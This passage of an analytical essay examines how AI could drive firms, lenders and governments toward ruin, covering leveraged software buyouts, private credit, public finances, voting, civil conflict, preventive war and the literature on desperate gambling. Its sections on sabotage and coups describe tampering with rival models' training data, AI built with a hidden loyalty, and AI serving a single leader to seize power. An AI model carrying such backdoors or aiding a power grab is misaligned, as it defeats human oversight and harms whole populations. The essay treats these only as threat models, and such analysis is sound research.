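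Citadel Securities (2026) replied that AI would not spread fast enough. It cited survey data showing that the share of working-age adults who use generative AI for work every day had been fairly stable, and argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In its figures from early 2026, unemployment was 4.28 per cent and job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent from a year earlier.

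Neither figure is strong evidence of whether firms are close to failing. An agent that runs a small employer's payroll can ruin Calder without increasing the number of daily users. Postings for software engineers can also rise while software companies fail, if those companies' former clients are hiring engineers to replace the software they used to buy.

Citadel's argument about computing costs is stronger. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing power, and firms would stop replacing workers once AI cost more than the workers did. But the price might have to rise a lot before that happened. In CitriniResearch's example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The extra AI costs $15 million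 and replaces $30 million of wages, so the price of AI could double before the saving disappeared. If the saving were smaller, rising computing costs would stop firms from replacing workers much sooner.

The reply also relies on national accounting. If output rises, total spending on it by households, businesses, government and foreigners must rise too, so total demand cannot collapse while output keeps growing. This is correct, but it only partly answers the scenario, in which real GDP falls from early 2027. Steady total demand also does little to protect any particular firm. If households spend less and technology companies spend more on data centres, total demand can hold up while restaurants and payroll firms lose their customers.

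According to Citadel, a lasting collapse in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited computing power. These are demanding conditions for a slump across the whole economy, but Calder's failure required none of them. For the loop to start, enough firms must be in trouble at the same time, which could happen in a few exposed industries while the economy as a whole grows.

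Both sides had something to gain from the argument. CitriniResearch writes for investors and refers to "our portfolios". Citadel Securities wrote its reply for institutional clients and marked it as not investment research.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tried to model the scenario. In the model, workers' share of national income falls as AI replaces them, and falls faster when weak sales squeeze profit margins and lead firms to adopt more AI. New kinds of work for people push it back up. Chen ran 2,000 simulations, varying the strength of these forces. In the median simulation, new work absorbed the workers AI had displaced. In about 14 per cent of the simulations, demand fell short by more than 30 per cent, which Chen counts as a crisis.

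The 14 per cent figure depends on the range of values Chen allowed for each assumption, so it is not the probability of a crisis. Some of the assumptions also favour a spiral. For example, owners of capital spend only 15 per cent of their income in the model, while the empirical estimates Chen cites are 30 to 40 per cent. Chen also gives a formula for how fast AI must improve before the decline becomes explosive, but the proof in the main text does not support it. In the proof's equation, a stronger tendency to replace workers makes their share of income more stable, which is the opposite of the claim. The simulations suggest that the result depends mainly on how fast AI improves and how quickly new work appears, but they do not show at what levels the danger begins.

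### How a lower valuation becomes a failure

CitriniResearch's memo refers to a crash in software shares in the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter it was published. A lower valuation can lead to failure if a company has borrowed against its old value, even though the drop itself takes no cash out of the company.

Suppose investors buy a hypothetical company, Tarn Software, for $1 billion, ten times its annual revenue of $100 million. They pay $600 million themselves and have Tarn borrow the other $400 million. Tarn earns $50 million a year before paying $40 million in interest. Then AI makes its product easier to copy. Revenue falls to $90 million and earnings before interest fall to $42 million, and buyers now pay only four times revenue for such companies. Tarn can still pay its interest, but it is worth $360 million, less than the $400 million it owes.

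Companies like Tarn rarely save up to repay a large loan; they expect to replace it with a new one when it falls due. If a new lender will advance only half of Tarn's $360 million value, the new loan covers $180 million of the old one, and the owners must find the remaining $220 million. They would be paying $220 million to keep a stake worth $180 million, the company's value minus its new debt. So they let Tarn fail, even though it has never missed a payment.

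A covenant, which is a promise in the loan agreement, can bring the crisis forward. If Tarn promised to keep its debt below 4.25 times annual revenue, it has broken that promise, because its debt has risen from 4 times revenue when it borrowed to about 4.4 times now. The lender may then be able to demand repayment, charge more or negotiate for control of the company, long before the loan falls due. Without a covenant, the owners may stay in charge for years with nothing left to lose, which gives them the motive and the time to gamble.

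Much of this lending now comes from private credit, in which investment funds, rather than banks, lend directly to companies. The funds manage more than $2.5 trillion worldwide. According to Chen, a meaningful share of this money has gone into buyouts of software and technology companies, on the assumption that their revenue would keep growing. CitriniResearch uses the customer-service software company Zendesk as its example. In 2022 two private equity firms bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion, with $5 billion of loans that depended on customers renewing their subscriptions. In CitriniResearch's hypothetical scenario, AI agents take over customer service and Zendesk defaults in 2027 by breaking its loan covenants.

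Private credit can also hide losses for some time. Listed shares are priced daily, but private credit funds mostly value their loans with their own models and report results 60 to 90 days late, according to Chen. In the scenario, fund managers value their software loans at 85 cents on the dollar when the prices of similar listed companies imply 50. The delay might spare some firms from a passing panic. It could also let many firms reach the same point as Tarn before their lenders react, and then all lose access to refinancing at once.

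Investors in private credit funds commit their money for seven to ten years, which protects the funds from the panic withdrawals that a bank's depositors can make. CitriniResearch argues that this protection is weaker than it looks, because large fund managers have bought life insurers and invested annuity holders' savings in private loans. When the loans go bad in the scenario, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, and the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

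Chen reports that the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, had already raised concerns about private credit. These included heavy borrowing, weakening covenants, unclear valuations and close ties between private equity firms and insurers. Rising interest rates or an ordinary downturn could expose these weaknesses even without AI. Chen thinks AI could add a shock that hits many borrowers together, even in portfolios that look well diversified.

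The last step in the scenario is from corporate loans to home loans. US residential mortgages total about $13 trillion, and lenders assume that a borrower with a good job will continue to have one. Chen calculates how the risk of default might change for a borrower who earns 1.5 times what the debt payments require. The yearly chance of default rises from about 2 per cent to about 18 per cent after a permanent 20 per cent loss of income, and to about 40 per cent after a 30 per cent loss. These figures come from an assumed formula, not from records of actual borrowers.

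According to Chen, a wave of such defaults would also require that the lost income not come back, that many borrowers lose income at the same time, and that they be unable to renegotiate their loans. Detroit met at least some of these conditions in the 2000s, when the decline of its car industry helped bring house prices down by 40 per cent. Local disasters like Detroit's have not always become national.

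Mortgages matter less to the loop than company loans because a household that loses its home has little to put under an AI system's control. Household losses feed back into the loop only if they weaken firms by reducing spending, or weaken lenders, which then refuse to refinance companies like Tarn.

### What has happened to jobs

Employers' announcements are the most visible evidence that AI is replacing workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite press reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason given in more than half the cases. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a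 year.

Such statements may exaggerate the role of AI. A company that hired too many people or is losing sales has a reason to blame AI for its layoffs, because this makes it look modern instead of badly run. Critics call this "AI-washing", and it would inflate any count based on employers' own explanations. Such a count could also miss jobs lost to hiring freezes, since a company that stops hiring has no layoffs to explain. Chen expects these freezes to appear before layoffs and to be harder to detect.

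Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also point to early signs that AI is affecting people entering the workforce, citing Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford working paper on employment. An effect mostly on new workers would reduce spending less than one on established professionals, who earn more and have mortgages to pay. The CitriniResearch scenario depends on the loss of well-paid, senior jobs.

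Chen compared wage growth across 22 broad groups of occupations in the United States. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in groups whose work was more exposed to AI, by about 6.5 percentage points for each unit on Chen's exposure scale. But the gap was already about 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in use. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.14). Chen also found no clear relationship between exposure and employment. Most of the later period came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the comparison provides little evidence about today's AI agents.

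Even solid evidence of layoffs would not show that firms were in trouble, because a company can replace staff and earn more as a result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs together with falling profits, a combination that ordinary models of cost-cutting technology do not predict. They expect it first in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of financial institutions. They say the pattern would require faster and larger displacement than had occurred when they wrote in March 2026, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

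### What has happened to firms

Bankruptcies are closer to what the loop's first link requires, but the figures so far show no clear wave of them. S&P Global's *US corporate bankruptcies decline in April to lowest monthly total in 2026* (2026) counts 229 filings by larger US companies in the first four months of the year, down from 242 in the same months of 2025. The 50 filings in April were the fewest in any month since mid-2024.

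Software is the obvious place to look for early failures, but bankruptcies there are too few to establish a trend in either direction. According to S&P Global's *Application software leads private IT sector bankruptcy filings* (2026), 30 private US information technology companies filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Half of them, about 15 companies, made application software, the programs that people use for particular tasks. One of these, the education software company Anthology, accounted for most of the $2.46 billion that all 30 owed, and it has since come out of bankruptcy under the name Blackboard. In the first quarter of 2026, only two private application software companies filed.

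Other counts point the opposite way. *Commercial Chapter 11 Filings Increase 76% for January 2026* (2026) reports a sharp rise in filings under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Many related filings raised the total, since one corporate group can file separately for many subsidiaries. In the same article, the head of the American Bankruptcy Institute blames higher costs, tighter lending and geopolitical risk for the strain on companies and families. Howland (2026), in *Octus First Day Midyear Review*, reports a record first half of 2026 for smaller Chapter 11 filings and names tariffs as what hit the largest companies hardest.

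None of these counts separates bankruptcies that AI caused from the rest. Companies that file for Chapter 11 usually explain to the court why they ran into trouble, so a researcher could count how many blame competition from AI. But a failing company can use AI as an excuse, just as an employer announcing layoffs can. The count would also have to exclude AI companies that failed for other reasons, such as Character.ai, a chatbot provider that filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", after several states and a number of families had sued over its chatbots.

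Bankruptcy figures also arrive late. Tarn might not file until two years after its value fell below its debts, and it might never file if its lenders extended the loan or took the company over privately. Calder would not appear in the figures during the nine months before its loan falls due, when its owners are deciding whether to hand the payroll accounts to an agent.

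## How AI pushes governments and political factions toward defeat

Creditors can't close a country the way a bank can close Calder Payroll over £10 million. Governments can raise taxes, borrow for longer or renegotiate their debts, so money trouble alone rarely brings them down. Elections, revolts, coups and wars are more dangerous, and AI could affect all of them. Mass layoffs from AI could drain the treasury and anger voters, and in poorer countries they could help rebels recruit. A rival that gained a large enough advantage from AI could also threaten to defeat a government outright.

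### Lost wages and public finances

Governments tax wages and support people who lose their jobs, so replacing a worker with AI can both reduce revenue and raise spending. Suppose a worker in an invented country earns £40,000 a year, of which the state collects £12,000 in income and payroll taxes. The employer replaces the worker with an AI system, pays a foreign supplier £12,000 a year for it, and keeps the other £28,000 as profit. A 25 per cent tax on that profit brings in £7,000, so the state's revenue falls by £5,000. If the state also pays the worker £9,000 in benefits, its budget is £14,000 worse off. A million such cases would cost £14 billion a year. A government that spends £1 trillion a year would find that loss, 1.4 per cent of its budget, unpleasant but survivable.

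Whether the state gains or loses money depends on what happens to the worker and the profit. If the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, the state gains £7,000. If the worker stays unemployed and the employer moves its profit to a tax haven, the state loses £21,000.

Italo Colantone, an economist who studies the politics of automation, is fairly optimistic about its profits. He told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so they produce income that a government could redistribute. He contrasts this with import competition from emerging markets, which led entire industrial districts to decline. But for a country that buys its AI from abroad, AI could be more like import competition than like robots. If a foreign AI agent replaced Calder, the employers who switched would save money, but the country would lose Calder's profits as well as its payroll.

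Benefit claims rise immediately, while a new tax can take years to pass. A government that borrows easily in its own currency can cover the gap. One that owes dollars and depends on call centres for its export earnings might have to cut spending during a slump, when cuts would lose it the most support.

### Voters who lose from automation

Research on industrial robots gives some idea of how voters might respond. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now works in a shop would appear safe from robots if judged by their current job. They combined these estimates with how easily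 machines could do those occupations and how fast the person's country was installing robots.

People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for other known influences on the radical-right vote, such as hostility to immigrants and worries about losing status. Something else in a country, such as a recession, might still affect both robot purchases and votes. An earlier version of the paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), addressed this by using the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict the pace at home. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

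Financial crises have had a similar effect on votes. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to extremes*, found that far-right parties increased their vote share by an average of 30 per cent after a crisis, which would take a party from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. Their data, described in VoxEU's *The political aftermath of financial crises*, cover more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since the 1870s. The researchers found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not start in the financial system. If that holds for AI, layoffs alone might change politics less than a wave of defaults on private credit.

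However, a larger radical vote does not necessarily mean that any faction faces ruin. The radical party is gaining votes, so it has less reason than before to take desperate risks. The parties it beats lose office, but in a working democracy their leaders keep their freedom and property and can run again in a few years. They would face ruin only if they expected the winners to jail them, ban their party or stop holding fair elections, and data on vote shares cannot show whether they expect that.

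The effects of financial crises also tend to pass. Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism*, which covers the same research, reports that far-right voting was back near its historical average a decade after a crisis. An established party that can survive a decade of poor election results has good reason to wait. The fall in satisfaction with democracy may be more worrying, since a party that trusts the system can accept a defeat it would otherwise fight.

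### Economic shocks and civil war

An armed revolt endangers a government more directly than a bad election does. But it is hard to show that poverty causes revolts, because war also causes poverty, and bad institutions can cause both. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) addresses this problem by studying economic shocks caused by changes in rainfall, which conflict does not affect. In the median African country, farmers irrigate only about 1 per cent of cropland, so a dry year shrinks the economy.

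Miguel and colleagues compared rainfall, economic growth and civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They counted a country as in conflict in any year when fighting between its government and an armed group caused at least 25 battle deaths, and 27 per cent of country-years met that threshold. A drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points. They suggest that armed groups recruit more easily when young men lack work, particularly where the state is too weak to stop these groups.

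The effect was no smaller in the sample's richer or more democratic countries, but these were all in sub-Saharan Africa. The method does not work in industrialised countries, where rain has little to do with growth. Even for Africa, the result is open to dispute. Ciccone, in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, pointed out that it relies on year-to-year changes in rainfall. Rainfall tends to return to normal after an extreme year, so a sharp drop may only mean that the year before was unusually wet.

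*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) uses changes in world prices, rather than rain, to study violence in Colombia. It compares regions that grew a lot of coffee or produced oil with regions that didn't, as coffee and oil prices changed. Violence rose more in the coffee regions when coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, and more in the oil regions when oil prices rose.

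These results differ because coffee and oil money go to different people. Coffee takes many workers to grow, so a low price cuts wages, and a farm worker gives up less by joining an armed group. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. Oil employs few people but brings large sums to local governments, which makes them more attractive to rob, and this is called the rapacity effect. Poverty can therefore raise or lower violence, because it makes fighters cheaper to hire but also leaves them less to fight over.

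Across whole countries, the two effects may cancel out. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) found that changes in export prices did not affect whether new conflicts broke out, even when the changes were large and the country was at high risk. Rising prices made existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. In an earlier version (2011), they also found little evidence that price shocks affected coups, and argued that journals' preference for striking results had probably distorted the field.

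In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) combined the results of 46 studies, chosen from more than 3,300 search results, in which world prices had changed for reasons outside the control of the places affected. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict. But higher farm prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil and for minerals that people can dig up by hand increased it. They estimate that the 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

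The farm result is less secure than the oil result. When Blair and colleagues allowed the true effect to vary from place to place, the average effect of farm prices fell by more than half and could have been due to chance (p = 0.165). Some exceptions still fit the theory. In one study they cite, higher banana prices worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms that relied on labour did.

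AI could cut wages for many people, as a coffee slump does, while producing large profits for a few owners and the government that taxes them, as an oil boom does. The evidence from Colombia suggests that both changes would make violence more likely. But a data centre is harder to loot than a gold mine because it is of little use without electricity, spare parts and skilled staff, so rebels would have to capture the state that taxes it. The countries in these studies were also much poorer than the world average and more prone to conflict. Layoffs in a rich country with unemployment benefits and a strong police force might produce no rebels. And a conflict that kills 25 people a year may not put the government in danger of falling.

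### Why a declining state may attack early

If two states know roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and save the lives and money. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how political scientists have come to treat war as a failure of bargaining for this reason. Bargaining can fail because states bluff about their strength, or because a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses the second cause in detail.

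Two hypothetical states, Arden and Belmar, share territory that yields £100 billion a year. A war would give the winner all the territory but permanently cut the yield by a tenth. Arden has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth an average of 0.6 × £90 billion = £54 billion a year to Arden and £36 billion to Belmar. Next year, a new weapon will raise Belmar's chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent.

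From then on, Belmar could expect 0.7 × 90 = £63 billion a year from a war. It would accept no less in a peaceful division, so Arden would keep at most £37 billion, £17 billion less than it can expect from fighting now. Belmar would promise Arden £54 billion a year for ever in exchange for peace, since the remaining £46 billion is more than it could expect from a war today. But once Belmar had the weapon, nothing would stop it from demanding more. It could compensate Arden in advance by handing over the whole £100 billion this year, but the extra £46 billion would cover less than three years of Arden's later losses of £17 billion a year.

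If Arden cares enough about the future, it attacks now. In general, if Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys, a patient declining state fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here the left side is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the right side is 0.1. If Belmar's chance rose by only ten points, the left side would be 0.09 and Arden would keep the peace. Since Δ cannot exceed one, no shift in power is large enough to meet the condition if war destroys more than half of what the states are fighting over.

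Neither state has misjudged the other, and more information would not help. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Arden is not gambling for resurrection either. It would survive the shift with £37 billion a year, and the war it chooses is a good bet on average. But in Powell's simple version, the losing side of a war ceases to exist, so the war has a 40 per cent chance of destroying Arden and a 60 per cent chance of destroying Belmar. Whichever state is losing becomes a desperate actor. AI could therefore bring a state close to destruction through a war that nobody started out of desperation.

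### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate all others. Its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to act before such a project succeeds.

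The rivals would have less to lose from other kinds of attack than from invasion. Spies could bribe or blackmail staff to tamper with training data, and hackers could quietly make a new model perform badly. If that failed, a state could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Under Powell's condition, a small shift in power is enough to justify an attack if the attacker would lose little by it. But in Powell's model war settles the dispute for good, while the victim of sabotage can rebuild and retaliate, so the attacker may gain only a delay.

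Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance, no state has much reason to try, and none has to face a rival with superintelligence. The threat would then prevent the ruin without which the loop cannot start.

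The same capabilities could also make peace less stable. In another of Powell's models, a state's chance of winning is higher by f if it attacks first and lower by f if its opponent does. Peace breaks down when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the share of the territory's value that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the value, peace breaks down once f exceeds about six percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and using such a weapon first would be an advantage. They also warn that a state could misread an act of sabotage and escalate, and they urge rivals to agree beforehand on what each kind of attack means.

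History suggests that people seriously consider preventive attacks but often hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers.

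### Coups with AI

AI could also help people inside a country overthrow its government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection:

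- A head of state or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only one leader.
- The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys.
- A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons or take over military robots.

The plotters might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because those battalions could stop the other troops from intervening.

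Most plotters in these scenarios have an opportunity and are not under threat, so the loop depends more on how their opponents respond. Suppose a president plans to replace soldiers with robots that obey the president alone. Even if the president sincerely promises to respect the next election, nobody could enforce that promise once the robots are in service. The opposition has the most power to resist while the army still consists of people, so it has a reason to act early, as Arden did. Powell finds the same commitment problem behind several models of coups and civil wars, though none of them involves AI.

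Foreign governments might also feel threatened. Forethought argues that if AI progress is very fast, the leading country could dominate all others, and whoever seized power there could control much of the world. A coup in that country could therefore bring other governments closer to ruin even if nobody attacked them.

### How sudden and visible the lead would be

These arguments assume that one side's power will jump and that the other side can see the jump coming. Either assumption could be wrong.

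A lead in AI might take years to become a military advantage. Even if a model improves overnight, an army has to buy equipment, retrain its units and learn to fight in new ways, while its rivals copy what they can. Slow shifts in power are much easier to bargain over. Suppose Belmar's chance of winning rises by three percentage points a year for ten years, and both states value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Belmar could then take about £12 billion in the first year, £36 billion in the tenth and £63 billion a year after that. It would accept little at first because it could count on more later. At every stage, Arden would do better than it would by fighting, and Belmar would do no worse. If Belmar gained the same 30 points in a single year, Arden would still attack.

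The lead would also be hard to measure. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show how capable its model is. If a state hid its progress well, its rivals would not attack in time and might face defeat with almost no warning. If they overestimated its progress, they might attack a project that posed no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rumours alone could cause alarm and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

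Nuclear weapons limit the danger for the states that have them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that would let a state coerce others from AI that would cancel their nuclear deterrent, for example by locating every missile submarine. Only the second kind would leave a nuclear power at its rival's mercy. A government without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally could be defeated by much less advanced technology, such as better drones.

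### Direct evidence so far

None of this research shows that AI has already pushed a government or an army toward defeat. The European voting data end in 2015, the data on financial crises in 2014 and the African rainfall data in 1999, all before ChatGPT's release. Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about future systems, and Forethought says that all of its risk factors require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025.

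Widespread use of AI in a war would not be enough to show that it had changed either side's chances of winning. If both armies adopt similar targeting software at about the same time, those chances may barely change. If only one does, researchers would still have to separate the software's effect from that of extra shells, soldiers or foreign money. The political effects should be easier to study. Researchers could repeat the work of Anelli and colleagues with AI in place of robots, by estimating how easily AI could do each voter's likely job and how quickly firms in each country were adopting it. To find out whether any party had become desperate, they would also have to ask its leaders what they expected to happen to them after a defeat.

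## Whether actors facing ruin take the gamble

Calder's owners have a reason to bet the firm on an untested agent, but they could sell the firm instead. A government losing a war could still ask for peace terms. Researchers have studied this choice among companies, banks and wartime leaders for decades, and the answer varies a lot between groups. These studies cover bets on oil wells, risky lines of business, interest rates and battles, not AI systems. The evidence therefore bears only on the second link of the loop, from ruin to gamble, and on g, the share of ruined actors who gamble.

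### Why owners can gain from a bad bet

Suppose a company owes its lenders £100 million and has assets worth £80 million. If it closes now, the lenders get everything and the owners get nothing. It could instead stake its assets on a venture with a 10 per cent chance of raising them to £300 million and a 90 per cent chance of cutting them to £40 million. The owners keep whatever is left after the debt is repaid, so the venture gives them a 10 per cent chance of £200 million.

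| | If the company closes now | Average if it takes the bet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | £0 | £20 million | +£20 million |
| Lenders | £80 million | £46 million | −£34 million |
| Total | £80 million | £66 million | −£14 million |

As at Calder, the owners gain from a bet that loses money on average, because the lenders bear the loss. Economists call this risk-shifting. Jensen and Meckling set out the argument in 1976.

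A company doesn't have to be insolvent for such a bet to appeal. Suppose a company has the same debt but assets of £120 million, and a venture of the same size would either add £220 million or lose £40 million. Closing would leave the owners £20 million, while the bet is worth an average of £24 million to them. With assets of £130 million they would refuse the bet, because closing would give them £30 million and the bet only £25 million. The owners would prefer closing once assets exceeded about £124 million. A company with less than £40 million left couldn't cover the stake.

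*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2015) quotes Jensen and Meckling's warning that their own argument treats each decision as the last one. Owners who expect to borrow again will pay more for loans if lenders know them as gamblers. In the example, the bet stops being worthwhile if that reputation would cost the owners more than £20 million in later business. This would not deter an owner who plans to retire after this company.

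### Leaders who lose everything either way

Soldiers and civilians, rather than lenders, bear much of the harm when a wartime leader gambles by fighting on. In Downs and Rocke's model, the threat of removal that keeps a losing leader fighting also deters leaders from starting reckless wars. Citizens therefore can't easily remove the incentive to gamble without weakening that deterrent.

*Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) looks at what happens to leaders after they lose a war. Some stay in power, some only lose office, and some also face exile, prison or death. Only leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship, were likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lost moderately or disastrously. They were like the owners of the indebted company, who get nothing whether its assets are worth £80 million or £40 million. Wars that mixed regimes were losing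 lasted longer than other wars and killed more people on both sides.

Losing office does not always mean ruin. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) reports that only about 8 per cent of leaders who left office by regular means, such as an election, went on to exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those removed by a coup or other irregular process. Part of this gap may reflect the leaders themselves, since a brutal ruler is more likely to provoke both a coup and revenge. But the gap helps explain why a prime minister who expects to lose an election rarely starts a war, while a dictator who expects a coup might. Goemans argues that the German and Russian leaders of the First World War kept fighting after they realised they were losing because they feared what would happen to them after their removal, not just the loss of office.

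Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 shows how a leader facing ruin can take the gamble. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin had begun to purge his inner circle. Army units loyal to his deputy revolted, and the survivors fled into Tanzania. Amin sent troops after them, which began the war. Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, called the invasion "a desperate measure" to escape the results of Amin's failed plots against his own army. Obote was not a neutral witness, but Goemans reports that contemporaries agreed Amin's main aim was to deal with a threat from his own forces.

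Defeat in war can also lead military officers to gamble. Those who performed badly can expect their careers to end when the government reorganises the army. Goemans suggests that a coup may be their own gamble for resurrection.

The general claim that leaders start wars to save themselves has had mixed support. Goemans attributes this to earlier studies lumping together all the ways of losing office. He found that international conflict barely changed a leader's risk of regular removal but had a significant effect on the risk of irregular removal. In a later book, Chiozza and Goemans used this distinction to argue that leaders who expect to be removed by force have little to lose from a conflict and much to gain.

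After Amin lost his war, he retired abroad. Exile became less reliable for leaders like him in 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) uses this change to test whether leaders respond to the punishment they expect. Before 1998, leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to go. Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) contrasts Amin and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who left, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who clung to power. Assad did flee to Russia in December 2024, so exile was still possible for some leaders.

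This is some of the better evidence that the threat of punishment leads leaders to gamble. If brutal leaders were just more stubborn than others, they should have been more reluctant to leave before 1998 too. In a later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric argues that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs conflicts.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) used data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. It found that wars were less likely to end while a leader whom others held responsible for the fighting was in charge. *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (Prorok, 2015) counted leaders as responsible if they were in power when the war began or had family or political ties to the first leader. These leaders were between 65 and 96 per cent more likely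 than other leaders to be punished for performing poorly, 69 per cent less likely to make concessions, and about four times as likely to end the war in either a major victory or a total defeat.

Taking bigger risks should lead to both more victories and more defeats. But leaders who start wars may also believe in the cause more strongly than their successors, and so would refuse compromise even if nobody threatened them. The punishment figures fit Prorok's explanation better but don't rule this one out. Her case study of Angola has the same ambiguity. Several attempts at a settlement failed while Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA, and he kept fighting as his prospects dwindled. Peace came only after his death. Prorok attributes much of the failure to his fear of punishment, both by rivals inside UNITA and by the government.

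Some leaders find a less risky alternative to the gamble. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars between states were shorter when the losing side replaced its foreign minister. A leader may be able to blame the minister and then concede. The study tested only whether such changes shorten wars, not whether the leader then escapes punishment.

Researchers also disagree about which leaders are most likely to lose office after losing a war. *War outcomes and leader tenure* describes one camp that thinks democratic leaders are and another that thinks autocrats are, and argues that both neglect whether people blame the leader for entering the war. In the theoretical model in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025), democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble when their risk of removal rises. If the model is right, an ordinary fear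 of losing office can sometimes be enough to make a leader gamble.

### What failing companies do

The theory is hard to test on companies. Bad management can cause both financial trouble and reckless investment, so the two may go together even if neither causes the other. Researchers also have to measure how risky a company's plans were, not just how they turned out.

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, looked at when companies invested rather than measuring each project. A healthy company usually puts off big investments when the economy is very uncertain, because it loses little by waiting and may avoid a mistake. A company that is gambling has reason to invest at those times, because a more volatile economy raises the chance of a result large enough to save it. In 40 years of data, distressed companies invested more when uncertainty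 was high, and those investments created less value.

Gilje tested the theory in the oil and gas industry and found the reverse. A company can drill a development well in a field it already knows, or an exploratory well in search of a new one. Exploratory wells failed 26 per cent of the time and development wells 4 per cent. Because US companies must report their spending on each kind, Gilje could measure how much risk 184 of them chose to take between 1997 and 2010.

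The comparison used two falls in energy prices, in 1998 and 2008. Companies with similar debts before each fall suffered very different damage because they held different mixes of oil and gas. In the worst-hit group, the estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 per cent, while in the comparison group it rose from 4 to 18 per cent. The worst-hit companies cut the risky share of their spending relative to the others. Across the whole sample, that share was about 22 per cent lower in years when a company was among the most indebted quarter of companies.

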